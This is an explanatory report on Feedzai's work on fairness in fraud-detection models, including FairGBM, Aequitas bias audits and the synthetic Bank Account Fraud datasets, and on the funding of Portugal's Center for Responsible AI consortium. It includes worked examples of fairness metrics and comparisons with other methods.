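# Feedzai's fairness and explainability research and Portugal's Center for Responsible AI

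## Feedzai, the consortium and who funded the research

Feedzai, a Portuguese company headquartered in Coimbra, sells fraud-detection software to banks and payment firms. Its models score payments and applications for new accounts. The European Central Bank has chosen it to supply fraud detection for the planned digital euro. CMU Portugal's *European Central Bank Selects Feedzai to safeguard the Digital Euro* lists the agreement's estimated value as €79.1 million, with a ceiling of €237.3 million.

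The company also runs a research group. Feedzai's *Publications* list goes back to 2017, and many of the papers since 2020 deal with models that make more mistakes about some groups of customers than others, or models whose scores their users cannot interpret.

Feedzai belongs to the Center for Responsible AI (the consortium), a group of Portuguese companies and research centres. Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan, a programme for spending European Union pandemic recovery money, pays for about two thirds of it. Feedzai's scientists have presented their fairness work at the consortium's events, and some of that work is the consortium's output. But a different grant funded FairGBM, the company's best-known fairness method, and Feedzai released it before the members announced the consortium.

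### How a fraud model decides, and what counts as fair

When someone applies online to open a bank account, a model gives the application a score. A higher score means the application looks more like fraud. The model flags any application that scores above a threshold the bank has picked, and the bank refuses it. Otherwise, the bank opens the account.

In *FairGBM*, Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) used more than 500,000 real, anonymised applications to an online bank, collected over eight months, for an account that came with a credit line. About 1% were fraudulent. Accuracy is a useless measure at that rate, because a model that approved everyone would be right about 99% of the time and catch no fraud. They instead used the true positive rate (TPR, also called recall), which is the share of fraud cases the model catches, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of legitimate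 customers it wrongly flags. The aim was to catch as much fraud as possible while meeting a business rule that the FPR must not exceed 5%.

Assessing fairness involves comparing these numbers across protected groups, meaning people who share a sensitive attribute such as age or gender. The counts below are invented, but they keep the 1% overall fraud rate and the 5% limit.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
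|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent | 100 (0.5%) | 200 (2%) |
| Legitimate | 19,900 | 9,800 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Legitimate and flagged | 995 | 490 |
| TPR | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 5% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 5.3% | 6.1% |

This model satisfies *predictive equality*, which requires the FPR to be equal across groups. An honest applicant of any age has a 5% chance of being wrongly refused. The model fails *demographic parity*, which requires the share of people flagged to be equal across groups, whether or not they are fraudsters. In this example, the model flags older applicants more often because a larger share of them commit fraud and it catches fraud equally well in both groups.

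The general relation is simple. If *p* is a group's fraud rate, then

share flagged = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

When fraud rates are equal, equal TPRs and equal FPRs give equal shares flagged, so demographic parity and predictive equality agree. When fraud rates differ, the TPRs, FPRs and shares flagged cannot all be equal. One way to reach demographic parity in the example is to flag about 82 fewer older applicants. If all 82 were honest, the older group's FPR would drop to about 4.2%, which would break predictive equality. The bank could in theory keep both criteria by removing only fraudsters from the flagged list, but no bank would want this, because the model would then catch about 19% of fraud among older applicants and 60% among younger ones.

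The same fraud rates can put the criteria in mild or serious conflict, depending on how many people the bank flags. At a 5% FPR, most of the flagged applicants are honest (1,485 of 1,665 in the table), so the difference in fraud rates has little effect on how often each group is flagged. At a stricter threshold, with an FPR of 0.5% and a TPR of 50% in both groups, the model flags about 1% of all applicants. It flags 1.5% of the older applicants and 0.75% of the younger, so the older group is twice as likely to be flagged.

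Pedro Bizarro, Feedzai's co-founder and chief science officer, says in his slides for a 2025 talk, *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework*, that when prevalence differs between groups, one cannot optimise for several fairness metrics at once and has to choose. He recommends a decision tree whose first question is whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. Refusing someone an account is punitive. If the main worry is people who are wrongly refused, the tree leads to equal false positive rates. Cruz and colleagues make the same argument for predictive equality across age groups.

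Feedzai's researchers have not always used the same fairness criterion. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024), a method for correcting biased training data, aims at demographic parity, because if past discrimination has corrupted the fraud labels, an FPR computed from them is wrong too. But demographic parity does not measure how well the model predicts, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that a classifier guessing at random would satisfy it.

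### The consortium

Unbabel, a Lisbon translation software company, announced the consortium at the Web Summit technology conference in 2022, with a planned investment of €78 million and 21 new AI products. In a notice of 7 November that year, the law firm VdA (2022), itself a member, listed eleven start-ups, including Feedzai and the remote physiotherapy company Sword Health, eight research centres in Lisbon, Porto and Coimbra, and five established organisations in health, tourism and retail. Including VdA, that makes 25 members, the same number as on the official project sheets. VdA described the focus as AI systems that reduce bias and the harm technology does to groups facing discrimination, so Feedzai's research fitted the consortium's aims from the start.

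The membership has changed slightly since. *The Center for Responsible AI Project* (Henriques, Farinha and colleagues, 2024), Unbabel's own description, lists ten start-ups, still including Feedzai. It also explains how the consortium was meant to work. Start-ups, research centres and prospective customers formed small groups called "product pods", each around one product, with the start-up bringing the research problem. Research projects with no immediate market ran alongside the pods in five areas, including "Transparent, Fair, and Explainable AI".

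The best source on the funding is Mais Transparência, the Portuguese government's spending portal. Its *Center for Responsible AI* page lists a grant of €51.49 million, none of it a loan, of which the state had paid out €42.71 million (83%) by 19 May 2026. Consortium members put up the rest of the total, which is €77.7 million according to INESC-ID's *Center for Responsible AI* (2026), a project sheet from one of the research centres.

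Both sources give the project's start as 1 October 2021 and its end as 30 June 2026. An earlier sheet, VdA's *Center for Responsible AI*, gives the same start but an end date of 31 December 2025, so the project was extended by six months. Henriques and colleagues call it a 39-month project, which does not fit a start in October 2021. Counting back 39 months from the end of 2025 gives October 2022, just before the public announcement, and most of the work probably began then. The one-year difference affects what the consortium can take credit for.

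Unbabel did not complete the project. On 22 August 2025 TransPerfect (2025), an American translation company, announced that it had acquired Unbabel. Baker Botts (2025), the buyer's lawyers, describe a narrower purchase of key assets: the AI platform and language models, the customer relationships and "select employees". By then Unbabel had received €14.13 million of the consortium's public money, more than any other member, according to ECO News' *Sword Health proposed to take over leadership of Unbabel’s AI consortium* (2025). The consortium asked IAPMEI, the state agency that coordinates these projects, to approve a new leader, which ECO News understood to be Sword Health. INESC-ID's sheet confirms the change, listing Sword Health as leader.

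Has it ended? The scheduled date has passed, and two days after it Paulo Dimas, the consortium's spokesperson, talked about the project as one that was finishing its "first cycle". Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), an agency report of that interview, has his figures:

- €66 million invested by 31 March 2026, more than €20 million of it private
- 87% of the plan carried out, which he expected to pass 90% once the figures to the end of June were in
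- about 18 products with direct applications, plus a tool for rating the energy efficiency of models
- 25 patents, against a target of 20
- an estimated €39 million in sales from the products in 2027

A second wire report from the same interview, Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), adds 94 master's students and 45 people who completed doctorates. The targets in INESC-ID's sheet were about 80 and 50. All these figures are the consortium's own, given before the final accounts, and the sales figure is a forecast. The number of products fell a few short of the original target of 21.

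Feedzai's part in this is unclear. Henriques and colleagues report 18 product pods but describe only one, Unbabel's system for translating high-risk content. In the interviews, Dimas gives examples from Sword Health, Priberam (a tool for coding clinical records) and NeuralShift. None of these accounts identifies a product that Feedzai undertook to build.

Feedzai's share of the money is also unclear. Mais Transparência's *Feedzai* (2026) shows that the company received €6.16 million from the Recovery and Resilience Plan for a single project, paid in full by February 2026, but the entry omits the project's name. There are reasons to doubt that the project was the consortium's. ECO News ranked Priberam third among the consortium's recipients in August 2025, with €2.38 million, so Feedzai could not have received close to €6 million from it by then. The portal also assigns only €2.28 million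 of the consortium's grant to Coimbra, where Feedzai has its headquarters. Feedzai is also missing from ECO News's list of twelve members, although that list omits several other known members. None of this is conclusive, since a large payment could have come in the autumn and Feedzai could have done the work in Lisbon, but it would be a mistake to treat the €6.16 million as the consortium's spending on fraud research.

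### Who paid for which paper

For individual papers there is better evidence, because researchers normally name their funders in the acknowledgements.

| Work | Published | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| FairGBM (fair training) | Code 2022, paper 2023 | CAMELOT project, under the CMU Portugal partnership |
| Fair-OBNC (correcting biased labels) | 2024 | The consortium, in part; also Portugal's science foundation |
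| TimeSHAP (explaining scores) | 2021 | Funder not established; too early for the consortium |
| *How can I choose an explainer?* (study with fraud analysts) | 2021 | Funder not established; too early for the consortium |
| Aequitas Flow (bias audits) | 2024 | Funder not established |
| DiConStruct (explaining scores) | 2024 | Funder not established |

In the FairGBM paper, Cruz and colleagues credit CAMELOT, a project funded by the European Regional Development Fund and by FCT, the Portuguese science foundation, under CMU Portugal, a partnership between Carnegie Mellon University and Portuguese institutions. They also thank a Max Planck research school that supported Cruz. So FairGBM had public funding too, some of it European, but through another programme.

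The timing agrees with the acknowledgement. Feedzai's *News* dates the open-source release of FairGBM to 16 September 2022, about seven weeks before VdA's notice and before the October 2022 start that the 39-month figure implies. But the release came eleven months after the consortium's formal start, so someone could count it as consortium work from the official dates alone.

Fair-OBNC, by contrast, is the clearest case of research funded by the consortium. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues state that the consortium partially funded the work, and the grant number they give matches the one on the government portal. They name FCT as the second funder, through its support for the LIACC laboratory. The paper looks like the kind of collaboration the consortium was designed to produce, with authors from Feedzai, Fraunhofer Portugal AICOS (a member) and the University of Porto, whose engineering faculty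 is also a member.

TimeSHAP and the analyst study both appeared at conferences held before October 2021, so the consortium cannot have funded them. Aequitas Flow and DiConStruct came out while the consortium was running, so it may have helped fund them, but the dates alone don't establish whether it did.

### The TRUST framework and the 2025 keynote

On 25 November 2025 Bizarro gave a keynote at the consortium's annual forum, and his slides group nearly all of this research under the TRUST framework (Transparent, Robust, Universal, Secure and Tested). Each part of the framework has a set of themes and a short questionnaire. Under Universal, for instance, a company should ask itself whether it runs regular bias audits and has documented ways of reducing unfair outcomes.

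The framework does not appear to have come from the consortium, which Feedzai's launch announcement does not mention. Feedzai (2025) launched the framework that March at HumanX, an AI industry conference, as a guide for companies building generative AI and a way to stand out as AI became a commodity. The U then stood for "Unbiased" and the S for "Safe & Secure". By the November talk, the U had become "Universal", which also covers accessibility for people with disabilities.

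Bizarro then sorted existing work into the five boxes. TimeSHAP and DiConStruct went under Transparent; FairGBM, Fair-OBNC and Aequitas Flow under Universal; and the analyst study and a 2020 fraud-detection paper under Tested. The Secure box has no papers, only counts of security controls and audits. This is a useful summary of what Feedzai's researchers have worked on, but it is almost useless as evidence about the consortium, because the oldest of these papers came out years before the framework and before the consortium existed, and the slides don't list who funded any of them. A talk at the consortium's forum shows that Feedzai was still taking part in late 2025. Crediting the consortium with a particular method requires an acknowledgement like the one in Fair-OBNC.

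Bizarro also writes in the slides that people long assumed they had to choose between fairness and performance, "but that is not the case anymore". This claim matters more to a bank than the acronym does. He illustrates it with a chart of recall against the ratio of false positive rates between groups. Whether the claim holds depends mainly on the experiments that Cruz and colleagues ran for FairGBM.

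## How FairGBM trains a fraud model under fairness constraints

FairGBM is a modified version of LightGBM, Microsoft's widely used open-source program for training gradient-boosted decision trees. LightGBM adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It calculates each correction from a gradient, which is how much the loss would change if an applicant's score moved up or down slightly.

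The false positive rate changes only when an honest applicant's score crosses the threshold. Lowering a score from far above the threshold to just above it leaves the rate unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which scores to move.

### The smooth substitute and the training loop

Cruz and colleagues get around this by training on a smooth curve in place of the jump. Write *f* for an applicant's score in log-odds, so that *f* = 0 means a 50% chance of fraud, which is the threshold during training. For each honest applicant, the substitute for a false positive is

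log(1 + e^f).

The curve is close to zero for low scores and climbs steadily for high ones. Its slope equals the model's estimated probability of fraud, so training pushes an honest applicant's score down more strongly the higher it is.

Take two groups, A and B, where A currently has the higher FPR. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ × (A's average substitute − B's average substitute).

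Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that starts at zero and sets how much the fairness constraint counts. Each round goes like this:

1. Count the actual false positives in each group and take the gap between the two rates.
2. Fit a new tree to the gradient of the sum above and add it to the model.
3. Raise λ by the gap multiplied by a fixed step size.

FairGBM uses the smooth substitute to train the trees, but it uses the real rates to update λ. This matters because two groups can have the same average on the smooth curve and still have different FPRs. If the model overcorrects and group B becomes worse off, B's excess FPR increases a separate multiplier, which corrects the model in the opposite direction.

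Cruz and colleagues also constrain the fraud model's overall FPR to at most 5%, using a separate multiplier. They add this constraint because parity holds only at the training threshold, so a bank that later moved the threshold to bring its FPR to 5% could lose parity. As long as more than 5% of honest applicants score above the threshold, the multiplier grows, and the next trees push honest applicants' scores down in both groups while the threshold stays fixed.

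### One round by hand

Suppose there are only four applicants, all honest. Group A's have log-odds of 1 and −2, and both of group B's are at −2. Only the applicant at 1 is above the threshold, so A's FPR is 50% and B's is 0%, a gap of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, which is the default in the code that Cruz and colleagues released, λ rises from 0 to 0.05. If the scores stay where they are for the moment (to keep the arithmetic short), the next tree has to fit these pushes:

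| Applicant | Log-odds | Estimated chance of fraud | Push from prediction loss | Push from fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 73% | −0.183 | −0.018 | −0.201 |
| A2 | −2 | 12% | −0.030 | −0.003 | −0.033 |
| B1 | −2 | 12% | −0.030 | +0.003 | −0.027 |
| B2 | −2 | 12% | −0.030 | +0.003 | −0.027 |

The prediction push is a quarter of the estimated chance of fraud, because the loss is an average over four people. The fairness push is 0.05 times half of that chance, because each group has two people.

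The fairness term lowers A's scores and raises B's, even though the model was already right about both people in B. At this point the prediction loss is ten times stronger, so B's scores still fall, but more slowly. However, λ grows by another 0.05 in every round that the gap stays at 0.5. Once λ passes 0.5, the fairness term outweighs the prediction loss for B, and new trees push B's honest applicants towards the threshold.

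For an honest applicant, the ordinary prediction loss is also log(1 + e^f), so FairGBM in effect reweights the honest applicants. It gives A's more weight and B's less, and B's weight becomes negative if λ is large enough. The gap closes if A1 drops below the threshold or B1 rises above it. Either change satisfies the fairness constraint, but lowering A1 also reduces the prediction loss and helps meet the 5% cap.

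The trees can adjust the scores of A2 and B1 differently only if some feature in the data separates them. FairGBM needs each person's group for training but not for scoring. The scores may still depend on age through other features that are correlated with it.

(With more than two groups, the gradient in the paper multiplies the push on the worst-off group by the number of groups minus one. Differentiating the constraints directly doesn't give that factor. With two groups it equals 1 and makes no difference.)

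### Results on fraud and census data

The fraud data came from a large European consumer bank. Cruz and colleagues trained models on the first six months, chose between them on the seventh and tested on the eighth, because fraudsters change tactics and a random split would have overstated the models' performance. They divided applicants into those under 50 and those aged 50 or over.

The researchers trained 100 models with each method, using randomly chosen settings. They then repeatedly drew 20 of the 100 and kept the one with the best weighted average of TPR and fairness. The weight on TPR reflects how much a bank values catching fraud relative to fairness.

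The paper has no formula for the fairness score, but it is almost certainly the lower group's FPR divided by the higher group's, so 100% means parity. Bizarro's chart uses that ratio, and a score based on the difference could hardly fall to 36% when the overall FPR is about 5%. If so, 36% means the model wrongly flags honest applicants in one age group 2.8 times as often as in the other.

| Weight on TPR | FairGBM fairness | FairGBM TPR | LightGBM fairness | LightGBM TPR |
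|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.1% | 64.7% | 78.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 65.9% | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| 95% | 80.2% | 66.6% | 36.0% | 67.3% |

At a weight of 75%, FairGBM beats LightGBM on both TPR and fairness, but it still catches less fraud than LightGBM can at its best. LightGBM has no fairness constraint, so the only way to get a fairer model from it is to pick settings that happened to produce one, and those settings catch less fraud. Its TPR is 61.1% at that weight, compared with 67.3% when catching fraud is nearly all that counts. FairGBM's TPR is 0.7 points below that higher figure at 80.2% fairness, 1.4 points below at 87.5% and 2.6 points below at 90.1%.

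The 0.7-point difference is not statistically significant, so Bizarro's claim about fairness and performance is close to right on this dataset. However, the loss in performance seems to grow as the fairness target gets stricter.

On the fraud data, FairGBM's only serious competitor was a method not designed for fairness. Among the other fairness methods, grid search from Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness package, reached 98.4% fairness but caught only 23.7% of fraud at the 75% weight. Fairlearn's stronger method, exponentiated gradient (EG), trains a series of reweighted models and picks one at random for each decision. Cruz and colleagues left it out because it outputs only yes or no, so they could not set a score threshold to give a 5% FPR.

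EG did take part in tests on five datasets from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The main one, ACSIncome, has 1.6 million rows, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Fairness here means equal false negative rates for men and women. The results at the 75% weight were:

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Time to train all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairGBM | 81.7% | 99.3% | 9.9 hours |
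| LightGBM | 81.1% | 74.6% | 4.6 hours |
| Fairlearn EG | 81.6% | 93.8% | 99.4 hours |

LightGBM's best accuracy was again slightly higher, at 82.0% with 70.8% fairness. On the other four census datasets, FairGBM clearly did best on one and tied with EG on three. Its main advantage over EG is that it takes about a tenth of the time.

### The comparison that was missing

Cruz and colleagues discussed post-processing, the simplest approach, but didn't test it alongside these baselines. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. They argued that it requires knowing each person's group at decision time and can perform much worse than fair training.

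A year later, FairGBM's first author published strong evidence against the second argument. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on census and medical survey data, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including FairGBM. Fair models are hard to compare directly with ordinary ones because they are fairer but less accurate. Cruz and Hardt therefore first "unprocessed" every model by choosing group thresholds that maximised accuracy and ignored fairness, which showed how good the model's underlying scores were. They then took the most accurate model and set its group thresholds to reach each level of fairness in turn.

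That one model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness and on every dataset. FairGBM and EG were the best of the methods that build fairness in before or during training, but neither did better than adjusting thresholds after training. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model came from combining a fairness method with gradient boosting, though that method was never FairGBM. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the fairness method producing more accurate scores in the first place.

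For the census tasks, there is little reason to use FairGBM if separate thresholds are acceptable. It is unclear whether this also holds for fraud, because Cruz and Hardt measured accuracy instead of TPR at a fixed FPR, and they equalised true and false positive rates together, across racial groups. A fraud test would be easier to run. It would set each age group's threshold so that 5% of the group's honest applicants score above it, then compare the resulting TPR with FairGBM's 65.9%. Neither paper includes this test, which is the one a bank would most want to see.

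A bank might still prefer FairGBM. With separate thresholds, two applicants aged 49 and 50 with the same score can get different decisions because of their age, which may be hard to defend to a customer or a regulator. Separate thresholds also require the bank to know each applicant's group. Applicants normally give a date of birth, so the bank knows their age, but it often wouldn't know their ethnicity.

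### Who pays for equal error rates

Both approaches face an older objection, that a method can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off, which philosophers call "levelling down". *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field adopted strict equality as its default and that enforcing it "creates avoidable harms for everyone involved". Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025) show in *M²FGB* how levelling down can improve a gap measure. If two groups have error rates of 10% and 20%, raising the lower rate to 15% halves the gap without helping either group.

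Two studies suggest that something like this happens in practice, though not always in such an extreme form. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight bias-mitigation methods, not including FairGBM, on 44 tasks with tabular data. Disadvantaged groups usually gained, but advantaged groups lost, and larger improvements in fairness came with larger losses. Results for threshold adjustment look worse in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). In 94.2% of the cases where threshold adjustment appeared to improve fairness, either a gap between groups widened or the worst-off group did worse.

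In FairGBM's fraud experiment, the 5% cap settles part of the question. The overall FPR is an average of the two groups' rates. If both models use the whole 5% allowance, any reduction for one group has to come with an increase for the other. Suppose the worse-off group makes up a third of honest applicants (the paper doesn't give the group FPRs, so these figures are only illustrative):

| | Fairness 36% | Fairness 80% |
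|---|---|---|
| FPR, worse-off group | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| FPR, better-off group | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| Wrongly flagged per 10,000 honest applicants, worse-off group | 291 | 192 |
| Wrongly flagged per 10,000 honest applicants, better-off group | 209 | 308 |

About 100 wrong refusals move from the worse-off group to the better-off group, and the total stays at 500. Because the worse-off group benefits, this is not levelling down in the strict sense. But the better-off group gets more wrong refusals, and a bank that reported only the ratio would hide that. Reporting each group's FPR before and after would be enough to show it.

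Chen and colleagues suggest applying the mitigation only to the disadvantaged group. In their tests, this kept most of the benefit without hurting the advantaged group, and it raised the overall rate of favourable decisions by only 0.01 on average. For a fraud model, this would mean lowering the worse-off group's FPR and leaving the other group's unchanged. The overall FPR would then fall below 5%, and the bank would probably catch somewhat less fraud, so the bank would bear the burden instead of younger or older customers.

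### Newer methods, admitted limits and the state of the code

Two groups of researchers have since compared FairGBM with their own gradient-boosting methods. Pereira and colleagues designed M²FGB to improve the result for the worst-off group rather than close gaps between groups. FairGBM did not beat it on any of four datasets when judged on accuracy and the worst group's TPR. M²FGB optimises that measure, so the result isn't surprising. FairGBM was faster, taking 0.6 to 2.2 times as long as LightGBM, compared with 1.7 to 4.1 times for M²FGB.

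The other comparison is more damaging because it tested FairGBM on a goal it was built for. In *OT-FairBoost*, Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026) predicted incomes in Tennessee while trying to equalise true and false positive rates between men and women. Ordinary LightGBM had a gap of 22.7 points. FairGBM cut it to 9.2 and their own method to 3.1, with slightly better predictive performance as well. They attribute FairGBM's weakness to the smooth substitute, which they say makes it enforce a relaxation of the target rates. That explanation is only partly right, because the trees learn from the substitute but the multipliers respond to the real rates. The test used one fairly small dataset of about 34,000 people, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own method doing well. Even so, FairGBM can no longer be assumed to be the best option of its kind.

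Cruz and colleagues acknowledge several limits themselves:

- Training takes roughly twice as long as with LightGBM.
- The method works only with gradient boosting.
- They tested only one smooth substitute, and others might work better.
- It handles fairness between groups but not between similar individuals.

The theoretical guarantee applies to a version of the model that uses a random number of its trees for each decision, so the same application could get different answers on different days. Using all the trees every time gave similar results in the FairGBM paper's tests, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

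In the code's documentation, Cruz and colleagues describe FairGBM as a research project and warn that its default settings are less robust than LightGBM's. They advise tuning the multiplier step in particular. This makes sense for fraud, where the gap between groups is a few percentage points rather than the 50 in the worked example, so λ would grow about ten times more slowly. The default tolerance also needs attention because it allows a gap of one percentage point, which corresponds to a fairness score of only about 82% when the overall FPR is 5%.

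Anyone can download FairGBM's code, but it is free only for non-commercial use. A bank that wants to use it has to contact Feedzai or buy the company's products, which Feedzai says include FairGBM. Cruz and colleagues maintain the current package, version 0.9.14, only for Linux. Development seems to have slowed, as their repository was last updated on 21 June 2024, according to a March 2025 listing.

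### Whether it could apply to RiskFM

Feedzai may be moving away from gradient boosting, the kind of model FairGBM was made for. On 24 March 2026, Feedzai (2026) announced RiskFM, a foundation model for financial data, meaning a single large model that learns from many institutions' records and can be used for many purposes. The company says RiskFM matches custom-built fraud models when trained on one customer's data and outperforms gradient boosting when trained on data from several institutions. In April it was still in research and not ready for general use, according to Feedzai's *RiskFM* (2026). Neither announcement discusses fairness.

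FairGBM almost certainly can't train RiskFM directly. RiskFM learns by predicting the next transaction in a sequence, as described in Feedzai's *Redefine Financial Risk Detection with AI*, while FairGBM works by adding trees. More fundamentally, measuring an FPR requires knowing who was honest, and predicting the next transaction involves no fraud labels. Fairness constraints could only apply later, when the model learns to score fraud.

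At that stage, if RiskFM can turn a customer's history into a set of numerical features, FairGBM could train a small tree model on them. Feedzai could also train a neural network using FairGBM's multipliers and its smooth substitute for the fairness constraints. FairGBM took the idea of pairing a smooth substitute with the true constraints from work that Google had already implemented for neural networks, although some of the theory behind FairGBM relies on properties that neural networks lack.

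Building fairness into a foundation model from the start seems to reduce accuracy considerably so far. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the mildest of four fair models improved demographic parity by 46.4% over TabPFN, a leading foundation model for tables, but its accuracy was 5.0% lower. The strictest improved parity by 88.7%, with accuracy 10.7% lower. Separate thresholds would be much easier to try because they work with any model that produces a score, and Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that they work best when the scores are accurate.

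## Auditing models for bias and correcting biased data

Every method in the last section depends on comparing error rates between groups, first to see whether there is a problem and later to check whether it has gone away. Feedzai's researchers make these comparisons, or bias audits, with Aequitas, an open-source program that began outside Feedzai. Feedzai Research's *Code* page credits the Data Science for Social Good Foundation for the program. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) described the first version in *Aequitas* while at the University of Chicago. Pedro Saleiro, the lead author, later joined Feedzai.

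### What goes into an audit and what comes out

The user uploads a table with one row per person, containing the model's score, the true outcome and the person's groups. Aequitas flags either everyone above a score threshold or a fixed number of people with the highest scores, then calculates the error rates in each group. It divides each group's rates by those of a reference group. The user chooses the reference group, such as the largest or a historically favoured one, and sets a tolerance for the ratios. The "80% rule", for example, accepts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

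For the invented bank in the first section, with applicants under 50 as the reference, an audit would give these results:

| Measure | Under 50 | 50 and over | Ratio | Passes 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 5.3% | 6.1% | 1.16 | Yes |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 1.00 | Yes |
| False negative rate (share of fraud missed) | 40% | 40% | 1.00 | Yes |
| False discovery rate (share of flagged people who are honest) | 94.3% | 80.3% | 0.85 | Yes |
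| False omission rate (share of approved people who are fraudsters) | 0.21% | 0.85% | 4.03 | No |

The model fails the last test badly because fraud is more common among the older applicants. If it misses 40% of fraud in both groups, more fraudsters will remain among the older people it approves. The model passes the test on the share of applicants flagged, even without exact demographic parity, because the 80% rule allows a moderate difference.

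A user who sees only this table can't tell whether the one failure matters. When Saleiro and colleagues tried Aequitas on real projects before its release, data scientists and policymakers complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on choosing between them. The researchers responded with a "fairness tree", which is almost certainly the decision tree Bizarro recommends in his slides. For decisions that help people rather than punish them, the tree leads to measures of those wrongly left out.

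In one case study, a US city wanted to offer support to the 150 people most likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000. Because support helps those who receive it, the concern was people the model missed. The false negative rate was useless because a list of 150 would miss over 99% of future reoffenders no matter who was on it. Saleiro and colleagues instead used the false omission rate, the share of people not selected who reoffended. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6.

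The city's existing rule, which ranked people by their recent contact with the criminal justice system, was more biased and less accurate than the model. Only 43% of the rule's 150 choices were right, compared with 73% of the model's. An audit of the model alone would have missed this, and the model's bias could have looked like a reason to reject it.

### What Aequitas Flow added

The original Aequitas could measure bias but had no tools for reducing it. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) added 15 methods for doing so, along with 11 datasets. The methods include FairGBM, as well as others that change the training data or adjust a finished model's scores. For each method, the program tries many settings and audits each resulting model. One chart shows which models offer the best combinations of fairness and performance, and another compares the methods, with confidence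 intervals.

The search over settings matters because a method's results can vary a lot with them, so comparing two methods at one setting each could easily favour the worse one. According to Jesus and colleagues, neither Fairlearn nor IBM's AIF360 had a built-in search or a way to compare methods. But Aequitas Flow handles only yes-or-no predictions, while the other two offer at least some support for predicting quantities.

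### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Researchers also need data to test on, but the popular fairness datasets are poor substitutes for a bank's. The most widely used one comes from the 1994 US census. Another, on German credit applicants, dates from 1973 to 1975 and doesn't reliably record their sex.

Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, released six synthetic datasets at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Each has a million applications, modelled on eight months of real ones to a large consumer bank. They credit CAMELOT, the project that also funded FairGBM. They built the datasets as follows:

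1. They trained 200 LightGBM models on the real applications, took the five best and pooled the features those models used most. This gave 43 features, which they cut to 30 by hand.
2. They added random noise to every column and sorted ages and incomes into bands, so the generator never saw anyone's exact details.
3. They trained 70 versions of CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables. Such a network has two parts, one producing fake rows and the other trying to tell them from real ones.
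4. They drew 2.5 million rows from the generator and kept a million, matching the real volume of applications and fraud rate in each month.

The base dataset keeps the pattern of the original, and the other five each have a deliberate bias:

| Dataset | Older group's share | Fraud rate, younger / older | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | Close to the original data |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Very small older group |
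| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | Large gap in fraud rates |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Fraud easier to detect among the young |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3% / 1.7%, later 1.5% / 1.5% | Gap in fraud rates disappears after six months |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Difference in detectability disappears after six months |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 ordinary LightGBM models on each dataset. On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud had an FPR ratio of about 0.3, so they wrongly flagged honest older applicants more than three times as often as younger ones. These models were not necessarily the best on the other datasets, especially Variants IV and V, where the bias pattern changes between the training and test data. A bank therefore can't assume a model that passes an audit this year will pass next year.

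The researchers suggest that the fraud rate is higher among older applicants because banks offer older customers larger credit lines, which gives fraudsters an incentive to impersonate them. If that is right, people pretending to be older commit the extra fraud, but genuine older applicants face the extra wrongful refusals.

Synthetic data can show whether one method beats another under a known bias, but not how a model would perform at a real bank. Jesus and colleagues warn against using models trained on these datasets to detect real fraud, because fraud changes quickly and depends on context. They also created some of the bias artificially, by adding two invented columns that make fraud easier to detect in one group. The data include age, income and employment status but not gender or ethnicity, so researchers can't use them to study those forms of discrimination. The versions of CTGAN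 with formal privacy guarantees produced data too poor to be useful, so the researchers relied on the noise they had added beforehand to protect privacy.

### Fairband, a search that rewards fairness

The ratio of 0.3 came from models chosen only for catching fraud. Fairband changes the choice and leaves the training method alone. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, a paper for the data mining conference ICDM, gave each candidate model the score

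α × recall + (1 − α) × fairness,

where fairness is the FPR ratio and α is the weight on recall.

Training hundreds of models in full takes a lot of computation, so Fairband uses a shortcut from an existing search method called Hyperband. It might start by training 81 models on about 1% of the data, then keep the best 27 and retrain them on three times as much. It repeats this until one model is left, trained on all the data. A version called FB-auto also adjusts α along the way. If the models so far average 60% recall and 30% fairness, it sets α to 0.35, so that fairness counts for more in the next round.

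The test used real account applications like those in the FairGBM experiment, again with the FPR limited to 5%. Averaged over 15 runs, the results were:

| Search method | Recall | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband, recall only | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| FB-auto | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| Fairband, equal weights | 52.6% | 81.3% |

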